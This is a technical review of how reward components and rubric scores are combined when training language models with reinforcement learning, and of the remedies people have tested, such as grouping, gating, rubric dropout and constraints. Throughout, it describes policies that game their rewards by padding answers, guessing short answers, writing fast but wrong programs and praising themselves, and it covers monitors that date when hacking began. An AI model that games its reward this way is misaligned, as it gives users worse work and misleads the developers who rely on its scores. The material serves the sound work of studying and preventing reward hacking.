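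Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a holistic score recovered nearly 40%. Both also raised coverage. Shortening the answers by 42% made little difference.

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed all credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% to about 38% of the total. Appropriateness did not improve despite this large change.

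A strong KL penalty preserved most of the appropriateness, but mainly because the policy learned little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty (β = 0.01) worked better, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

The added criterion complicates the paper's explanation. It rewards answers that address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With a sixth to a third of the total weight, it raised the plain sum's appropriateness by 8 points, almost as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it closely resembles the physician criteria. Its effect still suggests that the original rubrics lacked something. Researchers at Scale AI explained the same reversal that way in a study covered in the section on monitoring. The two remedies can be combined. With the added criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the holistic score reached 44.1.

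Strict grouping may not be necessary, since partial credit for each group did just as well. In all the successful versions, the judge no longer gives each criterion a separate score to be added into the reward. For medical answers, the simplest version is the holistic score, which needs no grouping and scored slightly higher than ProRubric for the larger model (47.6 against 45.8). However, it doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

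### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can earn reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. ProRubric won about two-thirds of decided comparisons when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but the untrained model won 80% when GPT-5.6-luna was.

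Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did better in medicine than any of the reinforcement learning runs. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six, so answers selected with a rubric can be good training data. However, the fine-tuned model lost about 5 points on a graduate-level science test, while ProRubric gained almost 3.

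The effect of a plain sum also depends on the type of text. To compare four domains, the researchers used a different appropriateness measure with four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The table shows the average change from the untrained model, next to the results of the edit test.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for extra material | Appropriateness after plain sum | Appropriateness after ProRubric |
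|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science rubrics often require a derivation, so just naming an item earned no credit. Appropriateness still fell because the policy added correct material that made the answers less focused. Grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points in science. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, which suggests the criteria needed rewriting as well as grouping.

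Writing improved by 16.0 points under the plain sum, although the reward for extra material was almost as high as in medicine. The researchers have no explanation for this. You can therefore use the edit test to find a bad incentive, but not to predict how much damage the incentive will do.

A plain sum can do better when the goal is broad coverage. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about the scientific literature, the plain sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric's answers summarised the main methods and sometimes left out rarer ones that the rubric asked for.

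### Make credit depend on prerequisites

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the separate criteria but reduce the credit for one criterion if another that it depends on has failed. For example, a summary should get little credit for explaining why a finding matters if it states the finding incorrectly. A language model marks these dependencies once for each rubric, before training. The adjusted score of criterion i is

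qi = pi · product over its prerequisites j of (qj + (1 − qj)·λ)

Here pi is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of credit an item keeps if its prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If the explanation scores 0.9 but the finding, its prerequisite, scores 0.3, a strong prerequisite lowers the explanation's score to 0.40 (0.9 · (0.3 + 0.7 · 0.2)).

A third kind of dependency, with λ set to 0, is for criteria that are relevant only in some cases. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should count only if the answer gives medical advice.

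The researchers tested the method, called GEAR, on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. A Qwen model averaged 72.6 with GEAR and 66.4 with the plain sum, while a Llama model averaged 73.9 and 66.6. Removing all credit whenever a prerequisite failed scored lower than the plain sum, at 64.0 and 64.1 respectively, probably because one mistaken verdict can then remove credit that the answer deserved.

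Better wording alone may provide more than half of the gain. When the researchers wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and added up the marks as usual, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. This change takes little work, so it is a good one to try first.

These benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so they might miss the kind of damage that the physician criteria revealed. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of decided cases, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and did not check the facts as experts. GEAR can also be too strict, as it kept only 65% of the credit in cases where people had labelled the prerequisite as met. Like grouping, it cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

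*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on verified final answers alone, but it includes several other changes.

### Drop criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still sum the criterion scores but randomly drop some criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the answers stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time.

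Randomly removing criteria doesn't change, on average, how much reward each one earns relative to the others. If the reward drops each criterion with probability f, each answer's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is multiplied by 1 − f. Removal also adds noise, most of all for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, but they describe this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

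They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions without dropout, the largest model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

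| Domain | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores were similar, so a developer who can detect the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, below the result with the full rubric. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed most scored even lower, at 27.0.

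If several criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping one doesn't help much because the others still reward the same trick. With three such criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, so that all three are dropped half the time. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

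Most of these results come from single runs, and scores can differ by about 3 points between runs. In the only setting with repeats, the 4B medical model, ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. Its reported gain of 2.8 points over ordinary dropout compares the later run of each method, but in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The improvement of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model is more convincing.

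### Check that the judge rewards the required content

All these methods rely on the judge to recognise whether a text meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this on 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 removed the information or action that a criterion required but left the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%.

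The actual content can therefore count for much less than the weight suggests. In the GPT-4o-mini test, including it raised the chance of credit by only 18 percentage points. Fan and colleagues explain that a criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't. Rescaling the scores to equalize these gaps is not a reliable fix, because it also magnifies the errors on criteria where the judge barely distinguishes the two kinds of response. In one test, rescaling reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

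In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion receives the lowest of the three scores. The reward also includes a score from a small reader model, which answers factual questions using only the response.

Between training stages, the method gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, but an optional criterion never outweighs a comparable required one. The method also uses the policy's responses to rewrite unclear criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It adopts a revision only if the revision improves agreement with stronger judges and preserves the original requirement.

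On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three models. Most of that gain came from changing the training algorithm. Dr. GRPO, without MetaRubric's changes, came within 1.8 points of MetaRubric on all three models and slightly beat it on HealthBench for one model. Each result comes from a single run.

When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the final revised rubric from the start, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench's accuracy criteria, below both ordinary GRPO with the original rubric (10.6) and the full method (13.0). They suggest that the revisions help because they match the errors the policy makes at each stage of training. If so, a developer can't simply reuse a rubric revised for one policy to train another.

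## Give one aspect priority when another is easier to satisfy

A policy tends to improve first on the aspect that requires the least new ability. If that aspect earns as much reward as a harder, more important one, the combined reward can rise while the important aspect gets worse, even when both scorers work as intended. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses this failure.

Under the paper's definition, an aggregation rule is open to multi-reward hacking if the policy with the highest average combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. The true reward is the quality the developer wants. Each scorer may be accurate, so the fault can lie entirely in how the rule combines their scores.

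### Two rewards of unequal difficulty

The analysis uses two yes-or-no rewards. The primary one might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary one for a short answer. For a given prompt, the policy can write three kinds of response:

- An easy response always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.
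- An empty response earns nothing.

Write f(1,0) for the combined reward when a response earns only the primary reward, f(0,1) when it earns only the auxiliary one, and so on. The expected rewards are

easy response: η·f(1,1) + (1 − η)·f(0,1)

serious attempt: η·f(1,1) + (1 − η)·(ρ·f(1,0) + (1 − ρ)·f(0,0))

A rule that treats the two rewards alike has f(0,1) = f(1,0). Subtracting the second line from the first then gives

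(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

The easy response therefore has the higher expected reward unless the two rewards always come together (η = 1), serious attempts never fail (ρ = 1), or success on only one aspect earns no reward.

The theorem is that GRPO then drives the probability of the easy response towards 1, whatever the policy wrote at the start. The proof uses the fact that raising a response's reward never lowers its standardised advantage if the rest of the group stays the same. Easy responses and serious attempts earn both rewards equally often, so those cases can be paired. In the remaining cases, the easy response scores the same as a successful serious attempt and more than a failed one. Its average advantage is therefore higher for any mixture of responses. The probability of an empty response falls towards 0, and easy responses gradually replace serious attempts.

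With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the easy response has an expected reward of 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. The easy response then has an expected true reward of 0.19 (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1) and the serious attempt 0.83 (0.9 · 0.91 + 0.1 · 0.1). The researchers calculated how training would proceed from a policy that writes 45% serious attempts, 5% easy responses and 50% empty ones. Because training reinforces frequent responses more often, serious attempts became more common at first and the true reward rose. Then the easy responses took over and the true reward fell to 0.19, which a developer who monitored only the early part of training would have missed.

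The theorem covers the sum and the average. For yes-or-no scores, it also covers the smooth minimum and the log-sigmoid formula, which gives exactly the same advantages as the sum for such scores. It does not cover the minimum or the product, which give no reward when only one aspect succeeds. It also does not cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately, although the researchers' calculations show the same takeover when η is small.

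The result also describes where training ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the easy response took a million updates to win. A real run of a few hundred steps might end long before any damage shows.

### Why a small weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give the easy reward a low weight, but GRPO can cancel it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short one earns w. In a group of eight, no answer is correct and two are short, so two rewards equal w and six equal 0. The mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w. The advantage of each short answer is

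(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

The weight cancels, so the two short, wrong answers get the same advantage at w = 0.001 as at w = 1. In general, when K of n texts get the easy reward and none gets the hard one, each of those K texts has an advantage of √((n − K)/K). Methods that change the weights during training, such as AMRP, have the same problem unless a weight reaches exactly zero.

Groups with no correct answer are common on hard prompts. If each answer has a 30% chance of being correct, about 6% of groups of eight have no correct answer. If that chance is 5%, about 66% do.

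*Multi-Reward Hacking* calculates how low the auxiliary weight has to be when no response can earn both rewards (η = 0). The table gives the highest safe value as a fraction of the primary weight.

| Success rate of serious attempts (ρ) | GRPO, 85% serious attempts at the start | GRPO, 10% serious attempts at the start | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
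| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.3 |

A 0 means that even a weight of 0.001 was too high. Training data usually mix easy and hard prompts, so a single weight would have to suit the hardest prompts.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a low weight keeps its effect. Any weight below ρ is safe in this model. Dr. GRPO with a small auxiliary weight is therefore a plausible alternative, but the paper's experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights.

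### Gate the easy reward

The paper's remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the auxiliary reward only to responses that earn the primary one:

R = P · (1 + λ·A)/(1 + λ)

P and A are the primary and auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0. A short wrong answer can never have a positive advantage, because no answer in its group can score lower. In the model with three kinds of response, the researchers prove that serious attempts now prevail from any starting point, as long as they sometimes succeed and easy responses sometimes fail to earn the primary reward.

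The bonus needs little tuning. With values of λ from 0.25 to 4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correctness and brevity solved between 25.4% and 28.2% of mathematics problems on a single attempt. Training on correctness alone gave 31.0%, and training on the plain sum of the two scores gave 11.9%.

### Tests on mathematics and programs

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3 models for 500 steps without a KL penalty. The primary reward was for correctly answering a hard mathematics problem. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens. In another, it was for giving a negative number as the final answer. This second auxiliary reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of unseen problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

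| Training reward | Brevity, 4B | Average tokens | Negative answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
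| Gate (λ = 1) | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

In the brevity setting, the 4-billion-parameter model ended up writing little more than a guessed number under every method except the gate. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the same model in the negative-answer setting, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but failed for the smaller model. The researchers tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

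The minimum failed even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It also gives none for a long correct answer, and only about 1% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers were under 200 tokens. Guessing was probably the quickest way for the policy to produce answers that were both short and correct. The gate avoids this by giving half the reward for any correct answer, even a long one.

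Adding a KL penalty did not make the summed reward work. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed to short guesses. With β = 1, it barely improved, solving 5.4% of problems on a single attempt, up from 4.9% before training.

The test was unusually hard on serious attempts because generation stopped at 512 tokens and the untrained model's answers averaged 497. Much of the model's low score probably comes from answers that were cut off. With a higher limit, more serious attempts would succeed, and training would push the model less towards guessing.

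The gate also had a side effect. In the brevity setting, 37% of the larger model's answers were short and wrong after training with the gate, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. These answers never earned any reward, so the model must have learned to be brief on problems where brevity was rewarded and carried this over to the others.

For programming, the primary reward was for passing all the tests. The auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do, or under 3 milliseconds, which none could. The table again shows pass@4.

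| Training reward | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Tests only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Dr. GRPO, plain sum | 0.132 | 0.391 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gate (λ = 1) | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

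Here the other methods made the models worse than before training, typically by teaching them to write programs that finish quickly but print wrong answers. The gate kept accuracy about the same as training on tests alone did. It also made programs faster in the 60-millisecond setting, cutting the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds for the larger model.

The gate's advantage was smaller when two Llama models learned to solve mathematics problems in under 128 tokens. With the gate, they solved 66% and 63% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 77% for both after training on correctness alone. On the larger Llama model, the plain sum and the minimum gave accuracies between 55% and 62%. A gate removes the reward for short, wrong answers, but shorter reasoning can still reduce accuracy.

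### Choose the primary reward by trial runs

A developer who doesn't know which reward is open to shortcuts can find out with a short trial run for each. TAG trains a separate copy of the starting policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has drifted:

drift = average of log(πtrial/π0) over the tokens that the trial policy writes

Here πtrial and π0 are the probabilities of a token under the trial policy and the starting policy. The reward that causes the smallest drift becomes the primary one. The researchers reason that a shortcut is usually something the starting policy almost never writes, such as a bare guess, so a reward that encourages shortcuts causes a large drift.

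Correctness had the smallest drift in all eight comparisons on the two Qwen models. On the 4-billion-parameter model, drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. In programming, it was 0.69 for speed and 0.04 for passing the tests.

The measure has to be taken on texts from the trial policy. The starting policy hardly ever produces a new kind of shortcut, so if 5% of the trial policy's responses use one, the measure taken on the starting policy's texts can rise by at most 0.051 (−log 0.95), however strange the shortcut is. On the larger model, using the starting policy's texts made brevity appear safer than correctness (0.15 against 0.68).

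An unimportant reward can also produce low drift. A scorer that gives every text the same mark produces no advantages, so its trial policy would hardly move and the test would select it. A fluency scorer might be selected for a similar reason if the policy already writes fluently. The trial runs are more useful for exposing shortcuts than for deciding what readers need most.

### Conditions, products and smooth gates

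Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, also tried paying an easy reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold:

conditioned reward = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, otherwise 0

They first tried lower weights. In the mathematics runs with a 4,000-token limit, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.4% before training.

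| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, GDPO raised accuracy above the untrained model's and still kept most answers short enough. The effect of lowering the weights also became predictable, with each reduction allowing more long answers. The condition helped GRPO less, and its accuracy stayed the same or fell by about a point on the other four benchmarks.

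The GRPO version is equivalent to the TAG reward. Adding λ times the conditioned length reward to correctness gives P·(1 + λ·A), which differs from the TAG formula only by a constant factor that GRPO cancels. The two papers therefore tested the same gate under different conditions. It prevented a total collapse in one and made a modest difference in the other, where the plain sum had lowered the AIME score by only about five points.

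A stricter gate can also work if the model can meet the easy requirement. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies correctness by a length reward that is zero for any answer at or above the median length of the group's correct answers. A correct but long answer gets no reward, as under the minimum rule that failed above, but this limit adapts to the prompt, so when several answers are correct, some of them usually qualify. On a 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 82.82% before training, 82.80% with the product and 80.83% with a sum. Answers became 46% shorter with the product and 42% shorter with the sum.

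The sum in that comparison already gave the length reward only to correct answers, so the two-point difference doesn't measure the effect of gating. The product also needed early stopping because accuracy on AIME dropped sharply after about 20 steps. The reported model comes from step 16.

A gate can open gradually when the primary score is a range. Verma, the author of the book on failed training runs, trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five parts. They were correctness, overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed ones. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then used

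R = F + F·σ(F) · (the other four parts)

where F is the correctness score. The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 at F = 1. Training without the gate survived but gave worse results.

This formula weakens the penalties as well as the bonuses, so it removes the penalty for wasted searches when the answer is wrong but applies most of it when the answer is correct. A developer who wants to discourage waste in all cases should leave penalties outside the gate.

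### Constrain the averages instead

Unlike a gate, which applies to each text, constrained training sets limits on a policy's average scores. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a score can be a good guide to quality up to some level and a bad one beyond it. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for word overlap with the real reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They measured quality by an average of other metrics for wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell.

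A proxy point is the value of a component reward beyond which raising it further lowers held-out quality, and it serves as the limit for that component. In an experiment with two rewards, the method for finding the limits was to track both rewards and the held-out quality over several runs, fit a surface that relates quality to the two rewards, and take its highest point. The best pair of limits differed from the proxy points found separately for each reward, because the two rewards are correlated. Another version uses less compute by searching for the limits during a single run.

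Training then adjusts the weights automatically. If component i has to average at least θi, its weight μi (a Lagrange multiplier) changes after each step according to

new μi = max(0, μi + step size · (θi − current average of component i))

An aspect's weight grows while its average score is too low and shrinks to zero once the score is high enough. In one version, the policy maximises the weighted sum while keeping each component at or below its limit. In another, it stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each component exactly to its limit. An upper limit is useful for an easy aspect such as fluency, because it removes the incentive to keep raising the fluency score of text that is already fluent.

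*Multi-Reward Hacking* tests a version of this method adapted to GRPO. It required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward, started that reward's weight at 0.5 and used a step size of 0.05. On the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@4 was 0.222 when the auxiliary reward was for brevity and 0.040 when it was for negative answers, no better than the plain sum. Once most answers earned the auxiliary reward, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. By then, the policy probably wrote too few serious attempts to recover.

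This result is weak evidence about the original method, because the adaptation set a minimum for the easy reward rather than a maximum, and GRPO's standardisation can cancel the effect of shrinking a weight until the weight reaches zero. Moskovitz and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within a small group of answers to one prompt. For a summariser, a minimum for average faithfulness would be the more natural constraint. Even if training met it, individual summaries could still contain serious errors, which a gate would penalise in each summary.

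### What a gate costs

A gate lets one scorer block the whole reward. A text that this scorer wrongly rejects loses credit for every aspect, while a bad text that it wrongly accepts can still earn full reward for the other aspects. GEAR's rubric tests showed how much harm wrong rejections can do, since removing all credit after a failed prerequisite did worse than a plain sum.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the veto removes. *CARE* (2026) keeps the general quality criteria in an ordinary rubric score, then multiplies it by yes-or-no checks for known tricks. Failing a single check reduces the reward to zero. For image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided veto:

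z after veto = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward, and v is 1 if a check finds a known trick. When v is 1, a reward of 0.8 becomes 0, but a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5, whereas multiplying by zero would have raised it to 0. Passing the checks earns no extra reward, so the policy has no incentive to maximise them.

A scorer can also fail to return a score. When this happens, *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, assigns a reward of 0.4. This acts as a penalty in a group where the other texts average 0.7 and as a bonus in one where they average 0.2. Leaving the text out of the group would avoid both effects, which matters especially if the missing score controls a gate.

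Hard prompts are another problem because, as with other strict conjunctions, the policy learns nothing from a group in which no answer passes. Verma warns that gating makes this worse on tasks where correctness is almost always near zero, and recommends starting with ordinary fine-tuning, partial credit or easier prompts. Under the rule used by Zheng and colleagues, even a correct answer gets no reward if it is the only correct one of ten, because its length equals the median length of the correct answers.

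Someone also has to rank the aspects. TAG assumes one primary reward and leaves cases with several, or none, to future work. Adding more easy rewards is less of a problem. When the reward included correctness, brevity and negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 45.2% of problems on a single attempt with the gate and 1.8% with the sum. With correctness alone, it solved 50.3%.

### A faithfulness gate for prose

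The experiments with TAG, HMPO and GDPO's conditioned length reward all trained models on mathematics or code, where a program can check whether an answer passes. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and its scores are sometimes wrong. None of these papers tested whether a faithfulness gate improves summaries, but the three invented summaries show how much the gate's design matters.

In the table, style is the average of fluency and coherence. The threshold gates give a reward of (1 + style)/2 if faithfulness is high enough and 0 otherwise. In the last row, the reward is (1 + style)/2 multiplied by the faithfulness score.

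| Gate | A: balanced | B: partly invented | C: copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of at least 0.70 | **0.900** | 0 | 0.825 |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.85 | 0 | 0 | **0.825** |
| Multiply by faithfulness | 0.720 | 0.494 | **0.825** |

Any threshold above 0.50 and up to 0.80 puts the balanced summary first, a much wider range than the range of weights that did so. With a stricter threshold, only copying earns reward, and multiplying by the score also favours the copied summary. Even at 0.70, the copied summary (C) has a positive advantage (+0.61) when A, B and C form a group, because B's zero lowers the mean. The gate would therefore need to be combined with a relevance or originality score to make copying less attractive.

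Noise in the scorer affects the choice of threshold. Suppose the faithfulness score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.70, A fails 16% of the time and B passes 2% of the time. At 0.65, each error happens about 7% of the time. Averaging four independent ratings would make both errors rare, but repeated ratings from one judge are unlikely to be independent. Averaging also does not remove systematic error. For example, a gate based on the classifier used by Roit and colleagues would have given the style bonus to many summaries with invented details.

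Whether a strict gate is workable depends on the length of the text. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a summary with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, and 97% of groups of eight summaries would contain at least one without errors. A report with 100 claims is free of errors only 0.6% of the time, and just 5% of groups of eight would contain one. For long texts, the gate should require a minimum share of supported claims instead of requiring every claim to be supported.

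Prose may also need a gate less than mathematics does. The pull towards the easy response is proportional to 1 − η, and a well-written summary is often faithful too, so the two aspects may conflict only mildly. Style is not always the easier aspect to satisfy. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), the total rubric reward for open-ended text kept rising while communication style stagnated. In Verma's agent, agreement with the retrieved passages was one of the easy rewards and correctness suffered, so a gate on faithfulness would have protected the wrong aspect.

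A developer can check much of this before training by scoring eight summaries of each of a few hundred articles. If many articles have no passing summary, the threshold is too high for the current policy. If nearly all summaries pass, the gate will have little effect at first, but it will have more if the policy becomes less faithful as it learns to write more smoothly.

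## Watch each aspect during training and decide when to stop

Scoring samples before training tests the reward only on the starting policy's texts. Training then produces different texts, and some of them may earn high scores they don't deserve. The checks below are meant to catch such texts, and the easiest come first.

### Log every aspect and count score profiles

For every text, the training program should save the raw score on each aspect, the combined reward and the length. Scores standardised within a group cannot replace the raw ones, because their mean is zero at every step even when quality changes. Plotting the average raw score for each aspect separately shows when one improves while another gets worse. In the mathematics run described earlier, these plots would have shown that accuracy was falling while the total reward rose.

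Averages can still hide a mixture of two bad kinds of text, such as summaries B and C in the section on formulas. To catch this, the developer can label each score high or low and count how often each combination occurs. If 0.70 counts as high, the balanced summary A is high on all three aspects, the partly invented B is low only on faithfulness and the copied C is low only on coherence. If B's combination becomes more common, the policy is learning to write well-written but unfaithful text. In the mathematics run, the combination to watch was a wrong answer with full marks for format and length.

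These logs cannot show whether a scorer is right. A faithfulness score may rise because the summaries are better or because the judge is missing more errors. The logs also leave out any quality that nobody scores, such as flattery.

### Read the texts with the highest rewards

Training reinforces high-scoring texts the most, so they are a good place to look for a new shortcut. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with shortcuts they had planted. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself or a specific word. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed a threshold.

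A 4-billion-parameter model learned the shortcut in six of eight settings, starting at steps between 68 and 478. Shortcuts that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise took more than 450 steps to spread in both domains. A few hundred steps without a visible shortcut therefore don't prove that a reward is safe.

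The researchers also tested whether AI systems could date the start of the hacking from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores alone. An agent that compared early and late answers was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately found nothing in three of the six runs. Human readers should likewise put late texts next to early ones for the same prompts. (Every run in this test contained a planted shortcut, so it measured timing and not false alarms.)

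Reading works best for common habits. If a habit occurs in 5% of texts, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. For rarer habits, a program can list the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most since training began. Neither method will reliably find an invented date, because that requires checking the text against its source.

### Score checkpoints with held-out measures

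A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. In their rubric dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues could afford the stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Without dropout, the gap between the two judges' scores on medical questions widened from 29 to 44 points.

They drew conclusions from the direction of the curves and ignored the size of the gap. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers its whole curve, but it cannot make that curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. The share of texts that hit the limit is easy to log.

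A held-out measure can share the training judge's weakness. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. Held-out measures can also disagree with each other. For the news summaries of Ryu and colleagues, QuestEval fell while BERTScore rose.

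A developer who uses a held-out measure to choose the best of 30 checkpoints will probably pick one whose score was partly due to luck. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

### Compare blind with the starting model

In a blind comparison, readers see one text from the trained policy and one from the starting model, in random order and without scores or a rubric. They choose the better text and give a reason. Their answers can reveal that the policy has lost a quality nobody thought to measure.

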